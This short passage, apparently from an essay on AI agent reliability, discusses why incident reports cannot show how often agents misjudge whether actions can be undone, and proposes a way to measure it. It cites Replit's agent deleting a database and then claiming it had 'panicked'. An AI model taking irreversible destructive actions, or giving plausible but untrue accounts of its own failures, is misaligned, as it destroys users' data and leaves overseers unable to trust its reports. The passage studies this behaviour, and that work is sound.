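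These incidents can't show how often agents misjudge whether an action can be undone. Nobody counts the deletions that agents judge correctly, and a lost database gets more attention than an agent that stops to ask before acting. The agents' explanations are also poor evidence of what went wrong. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", but a language model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it describes the cause. To measure the rate, researchers would have to ask agents before each of many actions whether and how they could undo it, and then try to undo it on a copy of the system.
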